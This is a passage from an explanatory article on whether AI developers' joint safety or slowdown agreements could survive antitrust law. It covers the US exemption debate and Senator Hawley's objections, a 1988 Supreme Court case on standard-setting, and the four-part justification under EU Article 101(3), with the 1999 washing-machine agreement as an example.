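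In October, the Trump administration called the AI companies' bid for an antitrust exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, well beyond the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a Senate hearing that "there is no world" in which he would let such powerful companies collaborate outside antitrust law. He feared that they would collude and stifle competition.

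The fear of exclusion has a basis in earlier cases. In 1980, a fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the company behind the campaign could be liable under antitrust law. A group of leading AI companies that wrote its own safety standard could also exclude open-weight developers, for instance by requiring every developer to be able to withdraw its models after release.

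These objections are strongest against a broad exemption that lets the companies choose their own limits. Felstead himself opposes a general exemption and wants conditions that would stop companies from using a safety agreement to hide ordinary collusion. Government observers at meetings, published minutes and a ban on discussing prices would answer part of the criticism. Hawley might still object, since the companies would still decide how fast to compete.

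Neither a law that would make an agreement unnecessary nor an exemption that would make one safer is likely soon. Huamani reports that President Trump has rejected the calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". His administration therefore opposes both measures.

### European law

An American exemption would not protect the companies in Europe, where they also sell their models. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". It also covers coordination that falls short of an agreement, so public statements can create legal risk in Europe too.

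Unlike the American per se rule, Article 101(3) gives companies a chance to justify any type of agreement. They have to prove four things:

- The agreement improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
- Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
- Every restriction is indispensable to achieving it.
- The companies still face competition in a substantial part of the market.

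Developers could argue that safer AI is a form of technical progress and that no company can slow down alone without falling behind. They would find it harder to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, because a lower risk of disaster helps everyone, while the harm from delay falls on subscribers. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, some benefits to society as a whole can count if the consumers in the market largely belong to the group that benefits and gain enough to make up for their loss. AI customers would clearly be among those protected from a global disaster, but the companies would have to show how much the agreement reduced the risk.

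In 1999, the European Commission approved an agreement among manufacturers to phase out their least efficient washing machines. Buyers would pay more at first but save on electricity, and the Commission estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra purchase cost. The companies could still compete on price and make better machines than the agreement required.

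A minimum safety standard for AI would resemble the washing machine agreement, while a general limit on research would be more like the diesel cartel. The last of the four conditions would also be hard to meet if an agreement included every leading developer, unless they continued to compete strongly on price and service.

European companies no longer apply for advance approval of their agreements. They judge for themselves whether an agreement is lawful and may have to defend it later, although the Commission can give informal guidance on new questions. A restraint agreement could therefore operate for years before its members knew whether it was lawful, and a developer that wanted to leave could cite the legal risk.
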